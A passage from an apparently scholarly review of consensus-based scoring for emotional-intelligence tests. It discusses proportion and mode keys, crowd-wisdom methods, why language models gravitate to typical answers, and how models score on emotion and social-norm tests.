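The baseline also depends on whose answers go into it. Students and retired people may have different modal answers, so anyone who compares a model with "the typical human" has to specify the group.

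### Checking consensus against a dictionary

Rewarding people for choosing the most popular answer is only a problem if that answer is sometimes wrong. It is hard to measure how often this happens on emotion tests because they have no undisputed answer key. Several researchers have therefore made consensus keys for tests with known answers and counted the errors in those keys.

In 2013, Barchard, Hensley and Anderson tested proportion scoring on the Las Vegas Vocabulary Test, which has 60 items and a key from the dictionary. They used the answers of 353 people. According to Jobmann, who gives the results by difficulty, proportion scoring gave the most credit to the right definition 90% to 100% of the time on easy and medium items, but no more than half the time on difficult ones.

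| Difficulty | Correlation between people's consensus scores and dictionary scores |
|---|---|
| Easy | 1.00 |
| Medium | .85 to 1.00 |
| Difficult | .53 to .66 |

The correlations vary within a row because Barchard and colleagues also varied the number of items, and longer tests produced higher correlations. Each correlation is between two ways of marking the same answers. A correlation of .6 would be respectable between two different tests, but here it means that many people's ranks would change if the examiner marked answers by dictionary instead of by consensus.

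The researchers tried to improve the key by scoring everyone by consensus and making a new key from the answers of the top 10%. The correlations rose, but the new key was still right on no more than half of the difficult items, as one would expect if the people who agree most with a mistaken crowd get into the top 10%. A key made from the 10% who scored highest against the dictionary was right on 75% of the difficult items, but only someone who already has the answers can choose those people.

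Barchard and colleagues concluded that proportion scoring should not be used to assess individuals when the items are difficult, and they saw no reason why emotional intelligence should be an exception. That inference is reasonable, but a vocabulary test can't show how many items on an emotion test are difficult in this sense. There may be fewer of them, because everyone has been disappointed, whereas few people have occasion to use a rare word.

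A Croatian study by Mohorić, Takšić and Duran, *In search of "the correct answer" in an ability-based Emotional Intelligence test* (2010), used a test in which people choose which of six words is closest in meaning to an emotion word. The correct answers came from a dictionary. The most common answer among ten experts matched the dictionary on all 102 items. Scores from a mode key based on 197 high-school students correlated at .88 with the dictionary scores, while scores from a proportion key based on the same students correlated at only .52.

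So the students' most common answers were mostly right, but proportion scoring lost much of that information, probably because of how it weights items. The students did not agree much with one another, and when answers are spread over six options, the right one may be the most common even if only a third of students choose it. Mode scoring then gives it a full point, while proportion scoring gives it a third of a point and gives the item very little weight. Mohorić and colleagues preferred mode scoring partly for this reason, although Barchard and Russell recommend against it.

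Jobmann ran the same kind of check with simulated data, where the programmer sets the correct answers, and with 15,992 pupils' responses to 18 mathematics items from an international study. Consensus recovered the key perfectly on the mathematics items. In the simulations, it worked well when the respondents were able and the items easy, and these two conditions mattered most of those Jobmann varied. A test author without an independent key can't easily tell whether they hold, because when 80% of people choose the same answer, the item may be easy or it may have misled them.

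### Smaller groups lose points

Barchard and Russell object that mode scoring penalises the smaller groups within a norm group. Suppose the norm group is 70% women and 30% men. Shown a certain face, 60% of the women say it is sad, 30% angry and 10% scared, while 30% of the men say sad, 60% angry and 10% scared. Overall, 51% say sad and 39% say angry, so "sad" becomes the correct answer, and the women average 0.60 on the item and the men 0.30. If the norm group were 70% men, these scores would be reversed, even though nobody's ability to read faces had changed.

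Consensus scoring doesn't put the smaller group at a disadvantage if women and men have the same favourite answer. But a long test will usually have some items on which two groups differ, and the smaller group will score lower on those. Barchard and Russell point out that experts are a small group too, so using consensus scoring means assuming that experts are wrong whenever they disagree with everybody else.

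A separate key for each group would remove the bias, but it would also assume that all groups are equally good at the task, which is something a researcher might want to test. Barchard and Russell add that an employer who uses sex or ethnicity in scoring may be breaking the law, and that each group would need its own norm sample of around 100 people. Using experts' modal answers wouldn't reliably remove the bias, because the experts may be divided along the same lines as everyone else.

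They recommend proportion scoring, which gives the minority's answer some credit. In the example, the women would average 0.433 and the men 0.397, so most of the gap disappears. Barchard and Russell go further and argue that there is no reason to expect smaller groups to be disadvantaged, except in extreme cases. They show that a group can even score higher under another group's key than under its own. For example, members of a group that splits 50/25/12.5/12.5 across four options average 0.344 under their own key, but 0.375 under the key of a group that splits 50/50 between the first two.

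This shows that a smaller group need not lose, but the bias doesn't go away. Call the two groups' shares for each option *a*<sub>j</sub> and *b*<sub>j</sub>, and let the larger group make up a fraction *w* of the whole. If both groups agree equally strongly among themselves, so that Σ*a*<sub>j</sub>² = Σ*b*<sub>j</sub>², the larger group's lead is

(2*w* − 1) × (Σ*a*<sub>j</sub>² − Σ*a*<sub>j</sub>*b*<sub>j</sub>).

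This is above zero whenever the groups' answers differ. In the example it is 0.4 × (0.46 − 0.37), or 0.036. A smaller group can avoid the bias if its members agree with each other more than the larger group's members do, but there is no reason to expect this in general. Proportion scoring makes the bias much smaller, which is still a good reason to prefer it where groups are known to differ.

### Weighting people by their competence

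Cultural consensus theory is a more careful way to get answers from a crowd. Anthropologists developed it to work out what a community believes about a subject such as illness when the researcher doesn't know the answers and some informants know more than others. The method estimates how much each person knows and gives more weight to the answers of those who know more.

The product rule that makes agreement a sign of knowledge also lets us grade people without an answer key, by calculating their competences from how much they agree. After an allowance for lucky guesses, the agreement between two people is the product of their competences. Suppose this adjusted agreement is 0.72 for Ana and Ben, 0.45 for Ana and Carl, and 0.40 for Ben and Carl. The only competences that fit are 0.9 for Ana, 0.8 for Ben and 0.5 for Carl.

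In principle, the weights allow the method to overrule a majority. If a person with competence *D* knows the answer to a true-or-false question with probability *D* and otherwise tosses a coin, the chance of being right is (1 + *D*)/2, and the best weight for that person's vote is the logarithm of the odds, log[(1 + *D*)/(1 − *D*)]. With these weights, two people with a competence of 0.8 outvote ten people with a competence of 0.2, but not eleven.

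The method works only if there is one body of knowledge and people agree because they share it. *The relevance of traditional knowledge systems for ethnopharmacological research* states the assumption that the correct answer is the same for all informants and is the one most people give. If most people share a mistake, the method will rate them as competent and give less weight to the few who know better.

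Researchers check whether a group has a single shared view. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* describes the usual procedure, which breaks the table of agreements into patterns and measures the strength of each by its eigenvalue. If the strongest pattern is at least three times as strong as the next, the researchers treat the group as having one view. This catches some splits and misses others. If a group has two camps whose members agree perfectly with their own side and only at chance level with the other, the ratio of the eigenvalues equals the ratio of the camps' sizes. A 70–30 split therefore fails the test, but an 80–20 split passes, and the method then treats the 20% as ignorant.

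In *Do People Agree on What Makes One Feel Loved?*, Oravecz, Muth and Vandekerckhove (2016) applied a version of the theory to emotions. They asked 150 people to answer true, false or don't know to 53 statements beginning "Most people feel loved when". Their model estimates each person's knowledge *θ* and willingness to guess, and each item's difficulty *δ*. The chance that someone knows the shared answer is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>), so a person whose knowledge equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of knowing it.

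The model's answer matches the majority's on all ten items for which Oravecz and colleagues print figures, including the five on which people were most evenly divided. Almost everyone agreed that people feel loved when someone cares for them. On attending a religious ceremony, 51% of those who gave a definite answer said true, and the model's answer was also true. On feeling close to nature, 46% said true and the model's answer was false, though it gave the two answers nearly equal probability. In simulations, Jobmann also found only minor differences between this approach and ordinary consensus scoring.

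Siding with the majority is not a serious fault when judging statements about what *most people* feel, because their opinions are good evidence of it. But when the question is why Billy beat up Bobby, the method would probably repeat the popular mistake and express more confidence in it.

### Asking people what others will say

The "surprisingly popular" rule is meant for questions that most people get wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy published it in *Nature* in 2017, and MIT described it that year in *Better wisdom from crowds*. Each person answers the question and predicts how other people will answer. The rule selects the answer that got more votes than people predicted, even if another answer got more votes overall.

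The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg). *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) gives a version in which 60% of people wrongly say yes and expect 90% to say the same. The 40% who say no expect 60% to say yes, because they know the mistake is tempting. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78%. Only 60% actually say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the rule selects it.

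If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would say yes, but because it isn't, only 60% do. People who think it is the capital predict 90%, and people who know it isn't predict 60%. The average prediction is therefore between the two, above the actual 60%. The same argument works for any question with two possible answers, as long as an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false. With a large enough crowd, the rule then gives the correct answer even if most people are wrong.

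The proof assumes that people have a good idea of how many others would say yes in each case and that they report their views honestly. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the original rule is for people who don't answer strategically. Real crowds don't fully meet these conditions, but Prelec and colleagues still found that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence. The economist Aurelien Baillon pointed out to MIT that if people have no idea what others think and predict an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's.

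Unlike the other methods, the rule could choose the less common answer about Billy. Suppose 75% of people say that he was unhappy about himself and 25% that he felt very good about himself. If those who know the research on bullies also know that most people haven't heard of it, people might predict, on average, that only 15% would give the second answer. The rule would then choose that answer. A test taker who always gave the modal answer would get no credit for this item, so the modal-answer baseline would fall below 100%, which can't happen with an ordinary mode key.

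The extra question also separates what a person thinks is true from what they expect others to say, a distinction that consensus scoring does not make. A system that had learned only typical answers might be excellent at predicting what others say and have no independent basis for judging what is true.

But an answer can be surprisingly popular for bad reasons. If 10% of people hold a mistaken fringe theory about bullies and everyone guesses that only 5% do, the rule will select the fringe theory as correct. The votes and predictions don't show whether a minority is larger than expected because its members know something or because the public underestimated how common a false belief is. Test authors who used the rule would still need other evidence for the answers it picked.

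## Why language models are good at predicting typical answers

The surprisingly popular rule relies on people who can predict what others will say. Language models are trained extensively on a similar task, predicting the next word in text that people wrote.

### From matching text to picking the likeliest word

At each point in a text, the network gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then penalises the network by −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

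Suppose that a certain description of a face continues with "sad" in 60% of the training texts, "scared" in 20%, "angry" in 15% and "happy" in 5%. The network can't tell which word a particular writer chose. If *p*<sub>j</sub> is the share of texts that continue with word *j* and *q*<sub>j</sub> is the network's probability for it, the average penalty is

−Σ *p*<sub>j</sub> log *q*<sub>j</sub>,

which is smallest when *q*<sub>j</sub> = *p*<sub>j</sub> for every word. Putting everything on "sad" would be disastrous, because the penalty for a word with zero probability is infinite. At this stage, then, training rewards the network for matching the whole spread of what people write, including the unusual answers.

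If a model had perfectly learned the answer shares for Barchard and Russell's hypothetical face and drew its answer at random in those proportions, it would average 0.425 under proportion scoring, the same as the average person. Its advantage comes from decoding, the step in which a program turns probabilities into a word. Most programs have a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At *T* = 0.5 the share of "sad" rises from 60% to 85%, and at *T* = 0 the program always picks the most likely word. The model then scores 0.60, the most that the scoring rule allows, although the probabilities it learned have not changed.

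### What human raters prefer

Developers then train the model on human preferences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this narrows its answers further, because raters like familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge easily processed text as truer. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward that a reply earns as

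*r* = *r*<sub>true</sub> + *α* log *π*<sub>ref</sub>,

where *r*<sub>true</sub> is the reply's real quality and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that the model gave it before preference training, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. If *α* is above zero, raters reward typical replies over equally good ones.

To estimate *α*, *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt, taken from a public dataset, that raters had marked equally correct. The more typical reply still tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of *α* was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model measured typicality. Moving from one standard deviation below average to one above in relative typicality raised a reply's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. Some of this effect may reflect quality that correctness ratings miss, since a clear, well-organised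 reply is probably both more typical and more helpful.

The effect on the trained model follows from the usual objective, which rewards good replies but charges the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities, at a rate *β*. The ideal solution is

*π*\* ∝ *π*<sub>ref</sub><sup>*γ*</sup> × exp(*r*<sub>true</sub>/*β*), with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*.

When several replies are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, and the remaining factor has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/*γ*. A *γ* of 2 raises the probability of "sad" from 60% to 85%, and a *γ* of 3 raises it to 95%. Zhang and colleagues describe typicality as a tiebreaker and give the example of a model that tells the same joke about a mugged coffee five times in a row.

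Most questions on an emotion test are supposed to have a best answer, though. On each hard item of the hypothetical 20-item test, 20% of people choose the keyed answer and 50% choose the same wrong one. If the model starts with these shares, the formula implies that the keyed answer overtakes the popular one only if its true reward is higher by more than (*α* + *β*) × ln(50/20). Without the raters' bias, a lead of *β* × ln(50/20) would be enough, so the bias multiplies the required lead by *γ*. Whether the keyed answer gets that lead depends on raters recognising that it is better, and many presumably won't on an item that misleads half the public.

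### How little the answers vary

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured how far this narrowing goes. They asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, its answer changed to B, so the model was using the percentages in the instruction but giving only the more probable answer. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of attempts. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

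The same thing happened with questions from American opinion surveys. Jang and colleagues gave the model descriptions of imaginary respondents, with details such as age, education and political party. For 57% of respondent-question pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 50 attempts. It matched real survey results much better when they asked it directly what percentage of people would choose each option. They measured the mismatch by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 0.46 for the imaginary respondents' pooled answers and 0.22 for the model's direct estimates.

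OLMo-2's developers have released every stage of its training, so the researchers used it to find where the narrowing comes from. At each stage, they asked the model for answers in stated proportions and measured how far its answers were from those proportions.

| Stage of training | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| After learning to predict text | 0.236 |
| After training on example conversations | 0.321 |
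| After training on preferences | 0.411 |
| After rewards for checkable answers | 0.442 |

Preference training is only part of the explanation, because the researchers saw the same effect in a Mistral model whose published training recipe includes no reinforcement learning from human feedback. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work by Liu in which training on example conversations preserved variety and preference training reduced it. The two results conflict about the effect of training on example conversations, and this may well be because the researchers used different models and measures of variety.

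Some narrowing seems to come from learning itself. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained 10,000 small models on samples of an artificial language in which the true probability of every continuation was known. Most of the models' probabilities were more concentrated than the true ones. Both random and systematic errors in the learned probabilities raise the measured concentration, and another effect outweighed them only with the smallest samples.

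Low variety in a model's answers shows that it has settled on one answer, which is consistent with both the typical-answer account and the reasoning account. The last row of the OLMo-2 table shows that rewards for checkable answers, which favour being right, also narrowed the model's output. Similarly, a model that worked out Alfonso's feelings correctly would give the same answer 50 times out of 50.

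Different models also tend to give similar answers. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compared many models with people on standard tests of creativity, such as thinking of new uses for an object. The models' answers were much closer to one another in meaning than the people's were. Creativity tests have no single correct answer, so shared habits are a more natural explanation for this similarity than shared reasoning about the facts.

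### Likely text and popular answers

A language model's most probable answer may differ from the one most people would choose. People tend to write about notable events, so they are more likely to describe a supervisor's departure that ends in tears than one that leaves everybody mildly relieved. Prolific writers also contribute much more of the training text than most people, who publish very little, whereas a test counts each member of the norm group once and gives them all the same five options. The training text does contain some directly relevant material, such as advice columns, psychology textbooks and published surveys, but nobody has selected it to match a norm group.

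Language models' answers can be uniform without being typical of human answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports an example from a survey about drones, in which an open question asked how operators should handle people's data. The model-written answers resembled one another more than the human ones did, with an average similarity of 0.535 against 0.347. But only 11.1% of the model-written answers asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 29.6% of the human answers.

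Multiple-choice surveys show similar problems. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models' answers did not resemble those of human populations, even after correcting for the order of the options, which strongly affects models' choices. The models in that study are now old. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites findings that models' answers to the World Values Survey vary little and lean in a direction that changes from topic to topic. Because the direction changes, this bias is harder to correct for than a constant one.

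Models do better at ranking things by popularity. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), a simulation of shopping decisions, several models' brand choices correlated above 0.85 with people's across different promotions. When predicting whether people would buy anything at all, most models either gave the same answer in every condition or got the pattern backwards. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025), models gave low ratings to items people rated low and high ratings to items people rated high, but exaggerated both. This exaggeration does not lower a model's score on a multiple-choice test scored by the modal answer, because the model only has to pick the most common answer.

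### Predicting how people rate everyday behaviour

The best evidence that models can predict a human consensus comes from Strimling and colleagues. They combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and whistling, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus ride, to make 555 pairs. In January 2023, 555 Americans of varied age, education and politics each rated how appropriate the behaviour was in some of these pairs, from 0 to 9, which gave about 40 ratings per pair.

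The researchers then described the survey to GPT-4.5 and asked it to estimate the average rating for each pair, to two decimal places and without comment. They asked five times and averaged the results. The estimates explained 89% of the variation in the human averages (*R*² = 0.89) and were off by 0.68 points on average. None of the 555 participants came as close to the group's averages. A few months later, the researchers repeated the test with three newer models.

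| Model | Average error | Participants it beat | Participants it beat when rounding to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 had the highest *R*², at 0.91, despite its larger errors, which is possible because a correlation ignores a constant error.

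The human averages are uncertain, with a typical standard error of 0.32, so even someone who knew exactly what Americans in general think would miss them by about 0.25 points. GPT-4.5's error is well above that, so uncertainty in the averages explains only part of it. The table below shows how far each model's estimate was above or below the human average for five of the ten pairs on which GPT-4.5 did worst.

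| Behaviour and situation | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

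For reading in church, GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 where people averaged 6.43. The waving error seems to be specific to that one model, but all four models overrated kissing at the movies and underrated mumbling there. Strimling and colleagues suspect that books and films often show people kissing in cinemas but rarely show how this annoys the people behind them. If so, what is common in text misled the models about popular opinion. Mumbling is generally disliked, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk, and the models' ratings seem not to reflect this effect of the setting.

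Across all 555 pairs, the errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.29 and 0.60, so when one model overestimated a pair, the others tended to overestimate it too.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their comparison with people, which is that the models estimated the average rating while the people gave their own. Someone who hates singing on buses may answer 1 while knowing that most people would say 3. An estimate of the group's average also has an arithmetical advantage over individual opinions, which are spread around that average. The researchers reply that when people rate appropriateness, they are already estimating a shared norm. This reply has some merit, because people were asked what is appropriate, not what they like. But people who give their own view have no reason to move it towards everybody else's.

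A 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this flaw by having 320 people also estimate the average ratings for the same 555 pairs. The six models tested still clearly beat the average person. Many people chose extreme ratings, as if a behaviour had to be simply right or wrong, even though they were asked for an average. So the models' lead in the first study was not just a result of giving people a different task.

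The follow-up also found that the two kinds of error behave differently when researchers average them. Individual people made large errors, but each made different ones, and pooling their estimates improved accuracy dramatically. Pooling the models hardly helped. If all estimators are equally accurate and the errors of any two correlate at *ρ*, the error variance of the average of *n* estimates is

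*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*

times that of a single estimate. With *ρ* at 0.5, about the average among the four models in the earlier study, no number of models can cut the typical error by more than 30%. With uncorrelated errors, the average of a hundred people would have a tenth of one person's typical error. Combinations of people and models did best of all, since the people did not share the models' mistakes. The same arithmetic applies to emotion tests. If six models choose the same option, that is much weaker evidence for it than six independent opinions would be.

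### Agreeing with the majority

Strimling and colleagues told the models to estimate an average. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, also asked models for their own view, and the models did much worse. The study used 4,407 short statements from sources such as news stories, campaign emails, books of aphorisms and AI datasets. For each statement, people and models said whether they agreed with it, and then whether they thought most other people would.

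The 2,046 human participants, all in the United States, each rated 50 statements, and about 23 people rated each statement. A respondent's *consensus* score is the share of statements on which their own opinion matches that of the majority of participants who rated it. Their *awareness* score is the share on which they correctly predict that majority's opinion. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the two scores and take the square root to get an overall score for common sense.

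Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the human median of 79.4%. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, higher than 64.5% of the participants. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, scored 75.7%, lower than some much smaller and older models.

Differences between the tests may explain why models did worse here than at predicting norms, where they beat nearly everyone. Half of the common-sense score depends on the respondent's own opinion. Many of the statements are political or aphoristic, and people are divided about them. For example, 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", but most of another 21 people could easily have disagreed. Almost all the models did better on statements of fact than on statements about the social world. Nguyen and colleagues also told GPT-5 to leave out explanation and reasoning, which may have lowered its score. The participants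 had a slight advantage because their own votes helped to set the answer key. When the researchers gave each model a vote as well, GPT-5 rose only to 77.0%.

The two halves of the score are more relevant to the typical-answer account than the total. GPT-5's own opinion matched the majority on 71.9% of statements, while its prediction of the majority was right on 79.6%. So on at least 340 or so statements, it correctly predicted what most people think but gave a different opinion itself. Across all the models, the two answers differed about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, disagreed with the statement about showing up but predicted that most people would accept it.

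Models usually give the same answer to both questions, and there are two possible explanations. They may have only one answer to give. Or they may have opinions of their own that match their predictions, because many of the statements are ones that nearly everybody accepts, such as that a grain of sand is very small. The 10% of cases where the answers differ at least rule out the simplest version of the typical-answer account, in which a model's opinion is always its best guess at the majority's.

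Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether a model's probabilities reflect how divided people are. They treated a model with a 70% chance of answering "yes" as a population in which 70% agree, and scored each statement by how widely that population shared and recognised the same view. The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43, while scores from two random halves of the human sample correlated with each other at 0.60. Many models put nearly all their probability on one answer even where people were split. This fits what Jang and colleagues found, so a model's confidence is a poor guide to how much people disagree about a question.

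### Predicting the consensus and relying on it

A system that predicts the average rating of 555 behaviours better than almost any person could probably score well on many emotion tests by giving the popular answer. That does not show that it gets its scores this way, just as a doctor may know what most patients believe about antibiotics without basing prescriptions on those beliefs.

A model that can predict the consensus may not be doing so when it answers a test question, and it is safer to assume that it is for some questions than for others. For the STEU's questions about likely feelings, estimating the usual reaction is close to answering the question. On the STEM, most people might choose an action that doesn't work, and a model that could predict this might or might not use that prediction in its answer. The wording of the question clearly matters, since Jang and colleagues got quite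 different results from the same model when they asked it to describe the public's answers instead of giving its own.

A researcher could test whether a model is simply repeating the consensus by giving it each item twice, in separate conversations, asking once for the best answer and once for the option most people would choose. If the model correctly predicts a popular mistake but gives a different answer as the best one, it isn't simply repeating the consensus on that item. Matching answers are harder to interpret. The model may be giving its guess about the public both times, or it may have chosen its own answer and then predicted, as people often do, that others would agree.

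## What language models score on these tests

None of the main score studies asked models both questions. Researchers gave the models a test and compared the models' totals with people's, so evidence about how the models reached those totals must come from which items they got right and wrong.

### Tests with a consensus key

In 2023, Wang and colleagues gave the SECEU to 18 models, three of which could not complete it. The score is the average distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between a test taker's division of the ten points and the students' mean division, so lower is better. GPT-4's distance was 1.89 and the average student's was 2.79. On the study's IQ-like scale, which puts the average student at 100, GPT-4 scored 117, higher than 89% of the students.

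Answers that exactly matched the students' average would have a distance of zero, which converts to a score of 151. The best of the 541 students had a distance of 1.40, or a score of about 125. GPT-4's answers were fairly typical, but far less typical than the test allows.

GPT-4 may not have done better than someone who ignores the stories and gives each emotion 2.5 points. That person would be only 1.12 from the key on the item about Aunt Li's tumour, and 1.69 from it on an item about a model aeroplane that crashes. If the other 38 items are similar, their average distance would be about 1.4, level with the best student. Two items are a small sample, but the result is plausible because averaging the answers of 541 people who disagree tends to spread the points over all four emotions. This could also explain why a weak model like Curie scored above the human average, an oddity that Paech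 noticed.

The students answered in Chinese and the models in English. Wang and colleagues also tried several prompts on some models and reported each model's best result, an advantage the students did not have.

Wang and colleagues then tried to find out whether models reach their answers as people do. They correlated each model's distances from the key on the 40 items with the students' average distances. GPT-4's correlation was 0.28, higher than that of 67% of the students, who averaged 0.20. Koala, an early open model, reached 0.43, higher than 93% of the students, although its test score was higher than only 13% of theirs. They conclude that Koala may represent emotions as people do, and that models with unusually low correlations, such as Vicuna (−0.02), probably use a different kind of mechanism.

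This measure can't support that conclusion because it shows whether a model and the students make errors on the same items, but not whether they give the same answers. One test taker may overrate Aunt Li's fear while another overrates her sadness, and both can be equally far from the key. A model that always gave the students' average would have no errors to correlate. The correlations are also imprecise because there are only 40 items. GPT-4's correlation has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.54.

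The MSCEIT also gives credit for agreeing with other people's answers. In *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the Russian version three times, without the two sections that use pictures. Each scale has a human average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

| Area | Scores in three runs | Items with changed answers (two sections) |
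|---|---|---|
| Using emotions to help thinking | 85, 86, 88 | 40% and 40% |
| Understanding emotions | 124, 128, 117 | 10% and 25% |
| Managing emotions | 108, 103, 110 | 15% and 0% |

Someone who always gave the modal answer would get the top score in all three areas. GPT-4 did well at understanding emotions, but it was almost a standard deviation below the average person at using them, which includes choosing a feeling that would help with a task. It also changed its answers on 40% of those items, so it was probably guessing on some. Vzorin and colleagues suggest that this kind of knowledge comes from personal experience and is hard to get from text on the internet. If so, GPT-4 had little chance to learn the typical answers.

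In the last run, the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its answers to 25 questions about understanding emotions. Two psychologists found that GPT-4 gave a logical explanation, explicit or implied, for 8 of the 19 correct answers and 2 of the 6 wrong ones. The sample is small, but the results give little reason to think that the explanations reveal how GPT-4 chose its answers.

### A teamwork test with published item data

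In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots a German teamwork test scored with an expert key. It has 12 situations with four options each, and the test taker picks the best and worst options. In one situation, you and a team member are having a heated but factual argument about how to do a task. The options are to suggest a neutral mediator, ask to postpone the discussion, refute the other person's arguments until they give in, or insist on your own solution.

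The key comes from 109 team-development consultants, who rated how effective each option would be. A correct choice earns a point, and choosing the best option as the worst, or the reverse, loses one, so scores run from −24 to 24. The test's authors release the key only on request, so the chatbots are unlikely to have memorised it.

Over ten runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, Copilot 17.5, You.com's assistant 16.8, ChatGPT 14.5 and Gemini 13.9. The human comparison group of 276 applicants for pilot jobs, mostly young men, averaged 14.2. Mittelstädt and colleagues note that this group does particularly well on such tests, so a sample of the general public would probably have scored lower.

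The chatbots chose the correct option 70% of the time, the second-best 19%, the third-best 10% and the opposite one 1%. If their mistakes had been random, they would have chosen each wrong option about 10% of the time. A model that ranks the options well but imperfectly would make mostly mistakes that are close to the correct answer, but so would a model that gives popular answers, because the applicants' mistakes followed much the same pattern.

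Mittelstädt and colleagues also report how often people and chatbots were right on each decision. This is enough to estimate the modal-answer baseline, the score someone would get by always choosing the applicants' most common answer. More than half of the applicants agreed with the key on 21 of the 24 decisions, so the most common answer earns a point on each of those. The other three could each add a point, subtract one or do neither, depending on which option was most popular. The baseline is therefore between 18 and 24, most likely about 21, and probably higher than every chatbot's score.

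But Claude did not earn its points on the same decisions as someone who always chose the most common answer would. The table shows the three decisions on which most applicants disagreed with the key, then the four that Claude got wrong in every run.

| Decision | Applicants correct | Claude correct | All five chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 2, best option | 26% | 100% | 90% |
| Situation 11, best option | 29% | 100% | 48% |
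| Situation 7, worst option | 31% | 90% | 24% |
| Situation 4, worst option | 59% | 0% | 26% |
| Situation 9, best option | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Situation 1, best option | 64% | 0% | 58% |
| Situation 1, worst option | 69% | 0% | 28% |

Across all 24 decisions, Claude's success rates correlate at about −0.02 with the applicants'. Mittelstädt and colleagues report a correlation of 0.46 for the five chatbots together. A test-taker who always gave the most common answer and missed the first three decisions in the table would have a correlation of 0.76.

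This is evidence against a strict version of the typical-answer account, but weaker evidence for reasoning. Twenty-four decisions is a small sample, and young pilot applicants may favour different answers than the people who wrote the text Claude learned from. Claude may also have learned the standard advice of management books, which is probably close to what team consultants recommend. If the chatbots were working out the best response from the facts, it is surprising that they missed the consultants' choice in Situation 9 in all 50 runs, when 59% of the applicants chose it.

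The chatbots also rated how effective each option would be. Their ratings correlated at 0.78 to 0.87 with the consultants' and at 0.81 to 0.98 with one another's. At least two of the five chatbots ran on versions of GPT-4, so the five sets of ratings are not all independent.

### Five tests with expert and theory keys

Schlegel and colleagues tested six models in December 2024 and January 2025: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took all five tests ten times with the original instructions. The human scores come from the tests' original validation studies.

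| Test | Guessing | People | Models' average | Lowest and highest model | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 25% | 52% | 78% | 75%, 83% | 4.08 |
| STEU | 20% | 60% | 78% | 72%, 85% | 1.54 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 20% | 67% | 85% | 80%, 90% | 1.14 |
| GECo Regulation | 50% | 56% | 86% | 78%, 92% | 3.10 |
| GECo Management | 20% | 45% | 75% | 67%, 85% | 1.90 |

Every model beat the human average on every test. Average scores over the five tests ranged from 76% for Gemini to 84% for o1 and DeepSeek V3. OpenAI trained o1 to write out a long chain of thought before answering, while V3 normally answers directly, so a model could get a top score without writing out its reasoning.

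Some of the remaining answers marked wrong may not be mistakes. According to *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025), Dalal and colleagues gave the STEU to language models and asked people how plausible some of the "wrong" answers were. Some of those answers looked like reasonable readings of the situation.

The six models tended to succeed and fail on the same items, with an intraclass correlation of 0.88. Schlegel and colleagues do not say which version of this statistic they used. If 0.88 is the reliability of the six models' average, any two models correlate at only about 0.55.

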